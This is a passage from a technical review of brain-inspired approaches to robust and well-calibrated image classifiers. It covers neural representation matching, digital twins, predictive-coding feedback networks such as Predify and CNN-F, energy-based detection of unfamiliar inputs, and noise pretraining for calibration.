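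Mineault and colleagues asked the same question about adversarial attacks. They used an adversarially trained network, the teacher, as a stand-in for the brain and trained a second network, the student, in several ways. The task was MNIST-1D, a set of short artificial signals based on handwritten digits. In the representation-matching condition, the student was trained on clean examples to match both the teacher's labels and its similarity matrices at three layers. The results below are for the smallest training set and an L-infinity attack of size 0.16.

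| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and representation matching | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Representation matching therefore closed most of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. Combining it with adversarial training added at most about one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues point out that even one point is valuable, because gaining it through adversarial training alone could take about twice the computation.

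This is a favourable test for representation matching, because the teacher resisted the same kind of attack that the researchers used on the student, and they could observe all of the relevant activity without error. A brain offers neither advantage. Guo and colleagues showed that individual sites in IT are easy to disturb, so even a perfect copy of those sites' responses would not be immune to attack. When Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared.

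### Digital twins

Real recordings are noisy, and because an animal sees most images only once, researchers cannot average out the noise over repeats. When Li and colleagues trained a network on their raw single-presentation data, most of the robustness gain was missing. They solved the problem with a digital twin, a network trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to any stimulus.

A typical twin has two parts. A core shared by all neurons, usually a convolutional network, extracts features from the image. A separate readout for each neuron then combines these features into a predicted response. The twin can also take the animal's pupil size and running speed as inputs, to separate their effects on neural activity from those of the image.

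A twin predicts the same response every time it is given the same image, so its predictions don't include the random variation between repeated presentations. In the mouse experiment, similarities computed from single presentations correlated at 0.39 with those averaged over repeats, while the twin's correlated at 0.73. A twin can also predict responses to images that the animal never saw. Safarani and colleagues used one to generate V1 responses for every picture in their classification training set. But the training target then lacks any information that the twin did not learn, and it includes the twin's systematic errors.

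Mineault and colleagues estimated how much recording a good twin requires. They combined ten studies and fitted the curve

$$F=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\log t+c)}}$$

where *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are fitted constants, and *F* is the share of explainable variance that the twin predicts. Explainable variance is the part of a neuron's activity that depends on the stimulus and not on random variation. To reach 80%, the curves imply about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most three to four hours, so V4 would require recording over several days.

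These figures are rough extrapolations, and the studies used different images and processed their data differently, so the difference between mouse and macaque V1 may not be real. Nearly all of the studies used natural photographs and tested the twins on images like those in training. The times could be longer for unfamiliar images, which matter most for robustness.

The core and readout also need different amounts of data. If the core lacks features that a neuron responds to, more recording from that neuron will not help. The core improves slowly with more data, but researchers can train it on many animals together. Wang and colleagues trained the core of a large model of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. According to Mineault and colleagues, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse then gave the same performance as 76 minutes without the shared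 core. They therefore expect one session of two to three hours will often be enough for a good model of an individual neuron.

More recent models of macaque V4 are more accurate and much smaller. Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System* reports on a 2026 study in which Cowley and colleagues trained large models that predicted V4 responses over 30% better than competing models, then compressed them to about a thousandth of their size. Using the small models, the researchers traced how individual neurons combine edges and colours, and found a group of V4 neurons that respond most strongly to dots. This could help engineers copy a specific computation instead of a whole set of responses, though good prediction and small size do not show that the computation is robust.

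As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then tested it with adversarial attacks. Such a network, called a digital twin, could have the same weaknesses as any other network if it is trained only on clean images. They recommend recording neurons' responses to adversarial images and training twins on those as well. Guo and colleagues had already done this on a small scale, but to attack a monkey's neurons rather than to build a more robust classifier.

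## Recurrence and predictive feedback

Most of the networks described so far pass an image forward through their layers once. The visual cortex also has connections within each area and from later areas back to earlier ones, and primates seem to rely on them when an object is hard to recognise. Researchers have built similar loops into image classifiers, often following predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones and that the prediction errors drive perception and learning. Two such systems, Predify and CNN-F, improved accuracy by a few percentage points on noisy or adversarially altered images. But feedback can lower accuracy on clean images, and recurrent networks have not clearly outperformed feedforward networks of the same size.

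### Difficult images take longer

In 2019, neuroscientists searched for images that monkeys recognise easily but AlexNet, a feedforward network, does not. Two monkeys saw 1,320 pictures for 100 milliseconds each and chose which of two objects had appeared. The researchers selected 266 challenge images, on which the monkeys were much more accurate than AlexNet, and 149 control images, on which their accuracy was similar. They recorded from 424 sites in IT and trained linear classifiers to identify the object from the population response in each 10-millisecond window. They counted an image as solved once the classifier was as accurate as the monkeys.

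The solution appeared in IT after a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images. IT neurons started responding to both groups at the same time, so the extra delay arose after the signal reached IT. AlexNet's activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variance in the early IT response but less than 20% of it after 150 milliseconds. The researchers also followed some images with a scrambled pattern, which is thought to interrupt recurrent processing. This reduced accuracy more on challenge images than on control images at short viewing times, but not at 267 milliseconds.

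An extra 30 milliseconds is enough time for signals to travel between areas and back, but the delay alone does not prove that they did. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* describes a more direct test by Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, who worked on the 2019 experiment. They temporarily inactivated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, outside the ventral stream. Recognition declined most on images for which object identity emerges late in IT activity, and the classifiers applied to IT activity got worse only on those images.

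Recordings from humans give similar evidence. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that information about an image's category appears later in high-level visual cortex when people see the image more briefly. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* finds that recurrent activity changes responses first in early visual cortex and then in a later object area, where it shifts them towards more complex features.

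None of these experiments shows what the feedback computes. Extra time also does not protect people against every change, since Gaziv and colleagues' attacks on human judgement worked almost as well when people looked for longer.

### Estimates and errors

Rao and Ballard proposed the classic predictive coding model of vision in 1999. It has units that hold estimates of what is in the image, and units that signal the error between an estimate and a prediction of it. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, restate the model for two layers. If we leave out its nonlinear function and some regularising terms, the energy is

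$$E=\frac{a}{2}\lVert I-Ur\rVert^2+\frac{b}{2}\lVert r-U_h r_h\rVert^2$$

Here *I* is the image, *r* the first layer's estimates and $r_h$ the second layer's. The first layer predicts the image as $Ur$, the second predicts the first as $U_h r_h$, and *a* and *b* set how much each error counts. To interpret an image, the network keeps its weights fixed and changes its activity in the direction that lowers the energy:

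$$\Delta r=\eta\left[a\,U^{\top}(I-Ur)+b\,(U_h r_h-r)\right]$$

The error from below pulls the estimates towards values that explain the image, and the error from above pulls them towards the next layer's prediction. The step size is η.

Suppose that ten neighbouring pixels should all equal 1, but noise has set one of them to 0. Ten first-layer units each predict one pixel, and a single second-layer unit predicts that all ten have the same value. After a forward pass, each first-layer estimate equals its pixel and the second-layer estimate is their average, 0.9. With *a* = *b* = 1 and η = 0.5, the estimate for the damaged pixel changes by

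$$0.5\times[(0-0)+(0.9-0)]=0.45$$

The other nine fall from 1 to 0.95. At the next step, the damaged pixel's unit receives an error of −0.45 from below and +0.45 from above. These cancel, as do the errors for every other unit, so the activity stops changing. The energy has fallen from 0.45 to 0.225. Feedback has restored almost half of the missing value and slightly distorted the intact ones. This worked because most of the pixels were intact and the weights already encoded that the pixels usually match.

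Learning lowers the same energy by changing the weights. Each weight's change depends only on the activity and error of the units it connects. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, instead uses information from all later layers to change each weight, which is one reason many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it.

### Which way the predictions run

Predictions can also run from the image upwards. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, combine both directions in one energy:

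$$E=\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\frac{\alpha_{gen}}{2}\lVert x_l-W_{l+1}f(x_{l+1})\rVert^2+\sum_{l=2}^{L}\frac{\alpha_{disc}}{2}\lVert x_l-V_{l-1}f(x_{l-1})\rVert^2$$

where $x_l$ is the activity of layer *l*, from the image $x_1$ to the label $x_L$, *f* is an activation function, and *W* and *V* are the downward and upward weights. This covers three kinds of network:

- **Generative** networks have only downward predictions ($\alpha_{disc}=0$), like Rao and Ballard's model. They can reconstruct images but classify them relatively poorly.
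- **Discriminative** networks have only upward predictions ($\alpha_{gen}=0$). On small datasets they classify about as well as networks trained by backpropagation.
- **Bidirectional** networks have both, and Oliviers and colleagues found that they could do both tasks well.

The direction of prediction matters for robustness. In a discriminative network, a forward pass sets every layer equal to its prediction. At test time, when the label is unknown, this brings the energy to zero, so further inference changes nothing and the network behaves like an ordinary feedforward one, however noisy the image. Correcting the image requires predictions from higher layers.

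Oliviers and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels from images of handwritten digits and clothing. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, held the remaining pixels fixed, and let inference fill in the missing ones. The bidirectional network stayed accurate with up to 80% of the pixels missing, whereas the discriminative and backpropagation networks got much worse beyond 50%. This is an easier problem than noise or fog, because the procedure specified which pixels were missing. With ordinary corruption, a network has to infer which parts of the image are unreliable.

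### Predify: feedback for a trained classifier

Predify is a software package that adds predictive feedback to an existing network. Choksi and colleagues applied it to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two convolutional networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs:

1. Divide the network into blocks, five for VGG16 and eight for EfficientNetB0, and freeze its weights.
2. Give each block a feedback layer that reconstructs the activity of the block below, or the image itself in the case of the lowest block. Train these layers on ImageNet photographs without using the labels.
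3. Run a new image forward as usual. At this point, timestep 0, the answer is the same as the original network's.
4. Update each block in turn, from lowest to highest, and read out a new answer. Repeat this step.

The update for block *n* is

$$e_n^{\text{new}}=\beta F_n+\lambda P_n+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n-\alpha G_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the block's current activity, $F_n$ is the forward input from the block below and $P_n$ is the prediction from the block above. $G_n$ is the gradient, with respect to $e_n$, of the squared error in block *n*'s reconstruction of the block below. With the settings first used (β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01), the new activity is 80% forward input, 10% prediction from above and 10% previous activity, plus a small correction that improves the reconstruction. Choksi and colleagues added the separate forward term, which Rao and Ballard's model lacks, because it made training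 more stable.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, before feedback and after 15 timesteps.

| Noise strength | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.50 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.00 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

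Feedback raised EfficientNetB0's accuracy by 6.6 points under the heaviest noise but lowered it by about two points on clean photographs. For VGG16, the gains were smaller and the loss on clean photographs was negligible. Choksi and colleagues attribute the gains to the network's activity moving closer to its activity for the clean image. This shift occurred in every block, but the reconstructed pictures improved little. At the heaviest noise, their squared error fell by 6% for VGG16 and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0.

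On ImageNet-C, the original settings reduced errors for several kinds of added noise but did not improve the average over 19 corruptions. Choksi and colleagues then chose new settings using images with Gaussian noise, and the average improved for both networks. The new settings also helped a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already more robust to corruptions. These experiments do not separate the effect of the error term from the effects of the other feedback and memory terms, so they are weak evidence for predictive coding in particular.

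In a study posted in 2021 and published in 2023, Alamia and colleagues used Predify on ResNets. According to Choksi and colleagues, feedback always made these networks more robust when the settings could differ for each type of noise, but a single set that worked for all types was hard to find. This is a problem for deployed systems, because the type of corruption usually isn't known in advance.

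Choksi and colleagues attacked the networks with two gradient-based methods and, on 100 images, with HopSkipJump, which needs only the network's answers. All were standard attacks, not designed around the feedback loop. They succeeded somewhat less often as the number of timesteps increased, with a few exceptions, and the networks remained far less robust than the best defences. The test included only photographs that the network had classified correctly at every timestep, so it left out any on which feedback had already introduced an error.

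### CNN-F: regenerating the features

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, trained classification and feedback together. Their network, CNN-F, uses the same weights in both directions and alternates between inferring a label and generating the features that would fit it:

1. Convert the image into features *h* with the first few layers.
2. Run the remaining layers forward to get a score for each label. Record which units were active and which position had the largest value in each pooling region, a small patch that the network reduces to one number.
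3. Run these layers backwards from the label scores, using the recorded pattern, to generate features *g*.
4. Move *h* part of the way towards *g*, then return to step 2. On the next forward pass, adjust the later layers towards their generated activity in the same way.

The adjustment in step 4 is

$$h \leftarrow h+\eta\,(g-h)$$

With η = 0.1, a feature with a value of 2 and a generated value of 1 becomes 1.9. The process is meant to reach self-consistency, where the label, the features and the recorded pattern are each the most probable given the other two. After the first pass, the sign of the feedback to a unit also determines whether the unit keeps the positive or the negative part of its input.

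Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on clean Fashion-MNIST images. It was more accurate than an ordinary network under projected gradient descent attacks, especially for larger perturbations. Training with more feedback iterations increased the advantage, and extra iterations at test time corrected some wrong answers.

They also combined CNN-F with adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for networks that used two iterations, under attacks of L-infinity size 8/255. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs. An ordinary network has no loop, so its score is the same for both forms of each attack.

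| Test | Ordinary network | CNN-F, last answer | CNN-F, average of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean images | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Projected gradient descent on the first pass | 42.3 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| Projected gradient descent through the whole loop | 42.3 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| SPSA through the whole loop | 66.6 | 51.5 | 58.8 |

Comparing each network's lowest score shows a gain of about 6.5 points for CNN-F. On Fashion-MNIST, with one iteration, it gained 1.3 points by the same comparison for the last answer and 2.5 for the average.

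Huang and colleagues attacked the whole loop, but the results suggest that they did not find the strongest attack. An ideal attack on the final answer should do at least as well as one that targets only the first pass. Their gradient attack through the loop was no stronger than the first-pass attack, and it was clearly weaker against averaged answers. This is a form of gradient masking. They explain that they had to approximate the gradients of the sign-dependent activation rules, and that unrolling the loop makes the network several times deeper.

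SPSA, an attack that doesn't use those gradients, became far more effective when it targeted the whole loop. CNN-F was then less accurate than the ordinary network under the same attack. A better gradient attack through the loop might therefore remove some or all of the 6.5-point gain.

### Training deeper predictive coding networks

CNN-F and Predify both use backpropagation, but predictive coding can also replace it. Predictive coding training fixes the image and the correct label, lets the activity between them settle to a low energy, and then adjusts the weights. Until recently, this worked well only in fairly shallow networks.

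In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identify two causes. One is that activity can shrink towards zero or grow out of control as it passes forward through many layers. The other is that the energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest is the condition number, κ. Inference must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it progresses slowly along the flattest one. With a typical step size, the remaining error along the flattest direction is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step. If κ is 1,000, about 90% of the error remains after 100 steps. *ePC* (2025) describes a related problem in standard simulations, where the training signal decays exponentially from the output to the earlier layers.

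μPC addresses the unstable forward pass by rescaling each layer's input. In a network with *L* layers of *N* units, it multiplies the weighted input to each hidden layer by $1/\sqrt{NL}$. With this change, Innocenti and colleagues trained residual networks, in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, with up to 128 layers. Accuracy was competitive, even though the uneven curvature remained. But the tasks were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which much shallower networks can already solve.

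Harder images are still a challenge. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most changes to the inference procedure alone did not match backpropagation when training a 15-layer network on Tiny ImageNet. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) explores training on the full ImageNet dataset with methods that nudge the output towards the correct label instead of fixing it there. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, argues that competing with backpropagation at scale will require specialised hardware and more expressive architectures.

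Success would not necessarily make networks more robust. The μPC networks are discriminative, so at test time they classify an image in one forward pass, with no top-down prediction to correct the result. Innocenti and colleagues show that, for one class of simplified networks, μPC effectively becomes backpropagation as they get wider. In that case, there is no reason to expect the trained network to handle unfamiliar inputs differently from one trained with backpropagation.

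### When the first answer is wrong

Feedback starts from the network's first interpretation of an image, which may be wrong. If noise in the ten-pixel example had set seven pixels to 0 instead of just one pixel, the second layer's estimate would start at 0.3 and pull the units for the three intact pixels from 1 to 0.65. Similarly, if CNN-F first gives "shirt" a high score for a picture of a coat, the feedback generates features that fit a shirt. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by passing back the scores for all labels instead of only the highest-scoring one, so that "coat" still influences the generated features.

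Their results show that feedback can correct a wrong answer, since accuracy under attack rose with further iterations. But average accuracy can rise even if feedback makes some correct answers wrong. In the Predify results, feedback lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean photographs from 77.3% to 75.4%, so it must have made more answers wrong than it corrected. Under heavy noise, it had the opposite net effect.

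Neither study counts the two kinds of change separately or measures whether feedback makes a network more confident in an initial mistake. Those counts would show whether a network could benefit from using feedback only when its first answer is doubtful.

### Would a larger feedforward network do as well?

Running a recurrent network for several timesteps takes more computation than running it once, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. With Predify, each timestep adds another forward calculation and another reconstruction in each block. Choksi and colleagues compare the network with feedback to a single pass of the original network, not to a larger network given the same amount of computation. The choice of network mattered much more than the feedback. At a noise strength of 0.5, VGG16 with feedback reached 38.6%, while EfficientNetB0, a newer and smaller network,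 reached 57.7% without feedback.

An earlier predictive coding classifier lost its advantage when the feedforward baseline improved. Wen and colleagues reported in 2018 that feedback raised accuracy from about 60% to over 70%. Choksi and colleagues reran the code on CIFAR-100 and found that small changes to the learning rate brought the feedforward network's accuracy to 70%. Adding normalisation layers raised its average accuracy to 72%, level with the recurrent network.

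Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks on objects that were partly hidden, set against clutter, or scrambled. Some networks were feedforward, and others were recurrent, with connections within layers, from higher layers to lower ones, or both. The researchers also built deeper feedforward networks with roughly as many parameters as the recurrent ones. A mask shown straight after the image reduced people's accuracy in the harder conditions but not significantly in the easier ones, which supported the choice of images.

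Recurrent networks outperformed their smaller feedforward counterparts, but when Maniquet and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, recurrence made a difference of only about 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The most accurate network was VGG16, a large, purely feedforward model. Larger recurrent networks matched people's pattern of mistakes less well than smaller ones.

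The comparison used only 15 networks, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It matched the networks by parameter count rather than computation, but matching computation would probably not have favoured the recurrent networks, because they reused their weights over five timesteps. The networks learned only to classify images, and most of their training images were ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore tests recurrence in general, and feedback trained to predict lower layers might behave differently.

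The 2019 monkey experiment also suggests that depth can partly replace recurrence. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer of the challenge images than AlexNet did, and they predicted the late IT responses better than networks with eight layers. The images that the deeper networks still got wrong were ones that IT took even longer to solve. Recurrence lets a brain do more computation without more neurons, but engineers can often add layers instead.

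## Prediction error as a warning of unfamiliar input

Predictive feedback might be useful even when it fails to correct a wrong answer. A network that predicts its own input has some error left over after inference, and a large leftover error may mean that nothing the network has learned explains the image. The system could then abstain or ask a person for help. So far the evidence comes from toy problems. In one common type of predictive coding network, prediction errors were a worse guide to when the network's answers were wrong than its ordinary output probabilities were.

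### From leftover error to abstention

The ten-pixel network in the previous section, which predicts that neighbouring pixels match, shows how the warning would work. After inference, the energy is 0 for a patch of ten equal pixels and 0.225 for a patch with one damaged pixel. It is 0.625 for a patch with five pixels at 1 and five at 0, because no single value in the second layer fits both halves. A system could answer if the energy is below a threshold such as 0.4 and abstain otherwise.

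The energy is then a detection score, a number that a system computes from an input to decide whether to trust its answer. Researchers usually evaluate such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

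Suppose three familiar images have energies of 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones have energies of 3, 5 and 6. The unfamiliar image has the higher energy in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The system still needs a threshold. At 2.5, it would abstain on all three unfamiliar images but also on one familiar image. At 4.5, it would raise no false alarms but miss one unfamiliar image.

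The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a person. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. An energy of 3 doesn't give that chance directly, so someone would have to estimate it from past mistakes.

Each layer of a predictive coding network has its own prediction error, which could help show what is unfamiliar about an input. Li, Tang and Bogacz describe such a network in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*. In principle, an error could signal a strange texture if it occurs in an early layer, or a strange object if it occurs in a late one.

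Prediction errors can also rise during normal events. In *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, Cardoni and Leroux (2026) trained networks to predict the next frame of a video of a handwritten digit moving across a black background. They used the mean squared error as an anomaly score and then made the digit reverse direction or change into another digit. The score also spiked whenever the digit bounced off a wall, so a simple threshold on it could cause false alarms. The networks kept learning during the video, and with the new training method they soon treated the changed behaviour as normal. They did not report an AUROC for the anomaly score.

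### The energy landscape of bidirectional networks

A reliable warning requires low energy on familiar inputs and high energy everywhere else. To see where their bidirectional network has low energy, Oliviers and colleagues started with XOR, a toy problem with four valid inputs. Each input is a pair of numbers, each of which is −1 or 1, and the label indicates whether the two differ. After training the network, they computed its energy on a grid of points extending well beyond the valid inputs.

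- The **discriminative** network, with only upward predictions, had low energy over broad regions, including places far from any valid input.
- The **generative** network, with only downward predictions, had its lowest energy at the average of each class. In XOR, both averages are at (0, 0), which is not a valid input.
- The **bidirectional** network had narrow regions of low energy around the valid inputs.

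Adding the energies of separately trained discriminative and generative networks preserved both faults. Oliviers and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prediction need to share hidden layers. When they do, the downward predictions tie low energy to actual examples, while the upward ones stop different examples from merging into an average.

They also searched for images that the networks would treat as highly likely handwritten digits. They fixed a label, started from random pixels and let inference change the pixels until the energy was lower than for about 90% of real test digits. They evaluated the resulting images with the Inception Score, which is higher when the images are varied and a classifier can easily label them, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the images are statistically similar to real ones.

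| Network | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bidirectional | 6.05 | 44.4 |
| Separate discriminative and generative networks | 3.62 | 140.5 |
| The same pair, trained by backpropagation | 5.00 | 99.1 |

The bidirectional network produced realistic digits, while the separate predictive coding networks produced noisy, badly formed ones. Low energy was therefore a better sign of a real digit in the bidirectional network. However, Oliviers and colleagues did not test whether the energy separates digits from other images, such as clothing, and they report no AUROC. Their 2025 preprint lists a benefit for detecting out-of-distribution inputs among its contributions, but the 2026 conference version does not. The team also ran 50,000 inference steps to compute the energies of the test digits, too many to be practical for a system that needs a quick warning.

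### When unfamiliar images have low energy

Generative models give a reason for caution because they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. A detector that treated low-likelihood images as unfamiliar would do worse than chance on this pair of datasets.

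This can happen because the most likely image may not be typical. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values in a small colour image as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared values in a typical image then add up to about 3,072. An image of all zeros has the highest likelihood, but the model would almost never generate anything like it. Images with little variation can therefore have a high likelihood even if they are unlike the training data.

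Prediction error can also have this problem. In the standard predictive coding equations, the energy is the negative logarithm of the joint likelihood of the input and the network's activity, up to a constant, so low energy means high likelihood. In the ten-pixel network, a uniform grey patch leaves zero energy, even if every training patch was black or white. The generative XOR network has the same fault, since its energy is lowest at a point that never occurs in the data.

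The bidirectional network avoided this fault on XOR, but the search for digits does not show how it would treat smooth or plain images of other objects. Flagging unusually low energies as well as unusually high ones would partly remedy this. It would catch the image of all zeros, but not an unfamiliar image whose energy falls in the normal range.

Another approach is to represent uncertainty about what the network has learned. Standard predictive coding finds a single best estimate for each weight, which limits its ability to measure this uncertainty. *Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a probability distribution over the weights.

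### Comparing energies across categories

A network with only upward predictions reaches zero energy after a forward pass, so the leftover error cannot warn of anything. A possible solution is to test each label in turn and see how well it fits. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, studied this method in a common form of discriminative predictive coding. An ordinary forward pass sets the activity, and additional downward weights predict each hidden layer from the one above. The method works as follows:

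1. Fix the output to one candidate category, *k*.
2. Reset the hidden layers to their values from the forward pass.
3. Run inference and record the final energy, $E_k$.
4. Repeat for every category. The category with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy is the confidence.

The usual alternative is the softmax margin. Softmax is the function that converts a classifier's outputs into probabilities, and the margin is the difference between the two highest. The energies seem to contain more information because they depend on prediction errors throughout the network. But Cacioli argues that

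$$E_k(x)\approx -\log p_k(x)+R_k(x)+C(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of category *k*, $R_k$ is a residual and $C$ is the same for all categories. The confidence is therefore

$$E_{(2)}-E_{(1)}\approx \log\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}+\left(R_{(2)}-R_{(1)}\right)$$

with (1) and (2) marking the categories with the lowest and second-lowest energies.

The reason is that inference hardly changes the hidden activity. Fixing the output to "cat" mainly changes the prediction for the last hidden layer. The error there measures how far the image's representation is from the one the network has learned to predict for cats. This is nearly the same information the classifier uses to compute its probabilities. The remaining error comes from the earlier layers, and nothing in training makes it larger for wrong answers.

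Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.45 and a residual of 0.3, while "dog" has a probability of 0.40 and a residual of 0.1. Leaving out *C*, the energies are 1.10 for "cat" and 1.02 for "dog", so the residuals change the answer from "cat" to "dog". With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the same residuals would reduce the confidence from 1.25 to 1.05, but the answer would still be "cat".

Cacioli's CIFAR-10 experiments had six parts. One confirmed that inference barely changed the activity. Over 13 steps, the average change per unit ranged from 0.00016 to 0.0021 across layers, and the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. Another compared the softmax margins of networks trained by predictive coding and by backpropagation, and found no consistent difference. The other four compared the energy method with softmax on the same network. The AUROC in the table measures how well confidence separates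 right answers from wrong ones.

| Network | Energy | Softmax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard predictive coding | 0.766 | 0.871 |
| Backpropagation, with downward predictions added later | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| Predictive coding with noise during training | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| The same, averaging each weight update over ten noisy states | 0.754 | 0.831 |

Softmax was better every time. In the standard network, the energy method also labelled fewer images correctly (69.9% vs. 78.2%). Adding noise to inference at test time made it worse.

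These experiments used one random seed, a network with 2.1 million parameters and 1,280 test images. In a preregistered follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), Cacioli repeated the main comparison with ten seeds. Softmax was better in all ten, by 0.082 on average. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, reduced the gap to 0.037.

In bidirectional networks, the energy method was slightly better than softmax, with an AUROC of 0.832 compared with 0.824, but softmax reached 0.842 in the standard networks. The result provides little evidence about two-way inference, because downward predictions contributed less than 1% of the energy and the activity moved only about 1.6 times as much as in the standard networks. Cacioli had set a tenfold increase in movement as the minimum for a meaningful test.

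The mathematical argument does not apply to bidirectional or purely generative networks, to networks whose activity changes substantially during inference, or to energies without a cross-entropy term. It also does not apply to networks with skip connections or attention, and most modern image classifiers have at least one of these.

The experiments also do not show whether energy can reveal unfamiliar images, because all the test images came from CIFAR-10. The confidence measure may discard the part of the energy most useful for detecting them. If an image fits every category badly, all the energies may be high, but their shared part, *C*, cancels when one is subtracted from another. Using the lowest energy as the detection score would keep *C*, but Cacioli did not test this.

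### Training on noise before real data

A different brain-inspired approach tries to make a network's ordinary output probabilities more trustworthy. Before birth, neurons in the developing visual system are active without input from the eyes. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, imitated this by training networks on random noise with random labels before using real images. They later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2026).

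The goal is calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error groups *n* answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*. For example, a network might give 60 answers with 90% confidence and get 75% of them right, then give 40 answers with 60% confidence and get 60% of them right. Its error would be 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

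Untrained networks often assign a high probability to one category. Training them on noise with random labels corrects this, because nothing in the noise predicts the labels. With ten categories, assigning equal probabilities gives an average cross-entropy loss of 2.30, while always assigning 91% to one category and 1% to each of the others gives 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence towards 10%. Cheon and Paik found that confidence on CIFAR-10 and house-number images also fell towards this level, although the network had been trained only on noise.

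Cheon and Paik then trained six-layer networks on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks pretrained on noise were more accurate and had a lower calibration error than those trained only on images, and their average confidence no longer differed significantly from their accuracy. The benefit was largest for deep networks with little training data. They also report that, after training on real images, the pretrained networks were less confident on out-of-distribution inputs.

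Good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a trained network's outputs by a constant before the softmax. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that networks corrected this way were well calibrated on familiar data but did not reliably detect unfamiliar data and remained overconfident on random noise. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, detected unfamiliar data better. Both methods are useful baselines for noise pretraining, particularly on unfamiliar photographs, because the pretraining directly teaches low confidence on noise.

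Pretraining on real images is another strong baseline. It at least halved the calibration error on every dataset in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Noise pretraining needs no additional images, but its large benefit with small training sets may shrink when the network has already been trained on millions of photographs.

Overconfidence may come from continued training as well as from the starting weights. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that networks are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and become overconfident as it continues. Its method keeps the network's later predictions close to its early ones, which improved calibration in image classifiers and in language models such as Llama and Qwen. If most overconfidence develops late in training, better starting weights may not be enough to prevent it.

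## Whether more brain-like networks are more robust

Most experiments on brain-inspired networks copy one property of the brain and then measure robustness. Other studies compare many existing networks to see whether the more brain-like ones are more robust. The result depends on how researchers measure resemblance to the brain. Networks that better predict activity in V1 are more resistant to very small adversarial perturbations, but for most other measures of resemblance, the link to robustness is weak or absent. The clearest experiments test whether making a network more robust also makes it more brain-like, and they show that adversarial training does so in some respects.

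### Neural predictivity and Brain-Score

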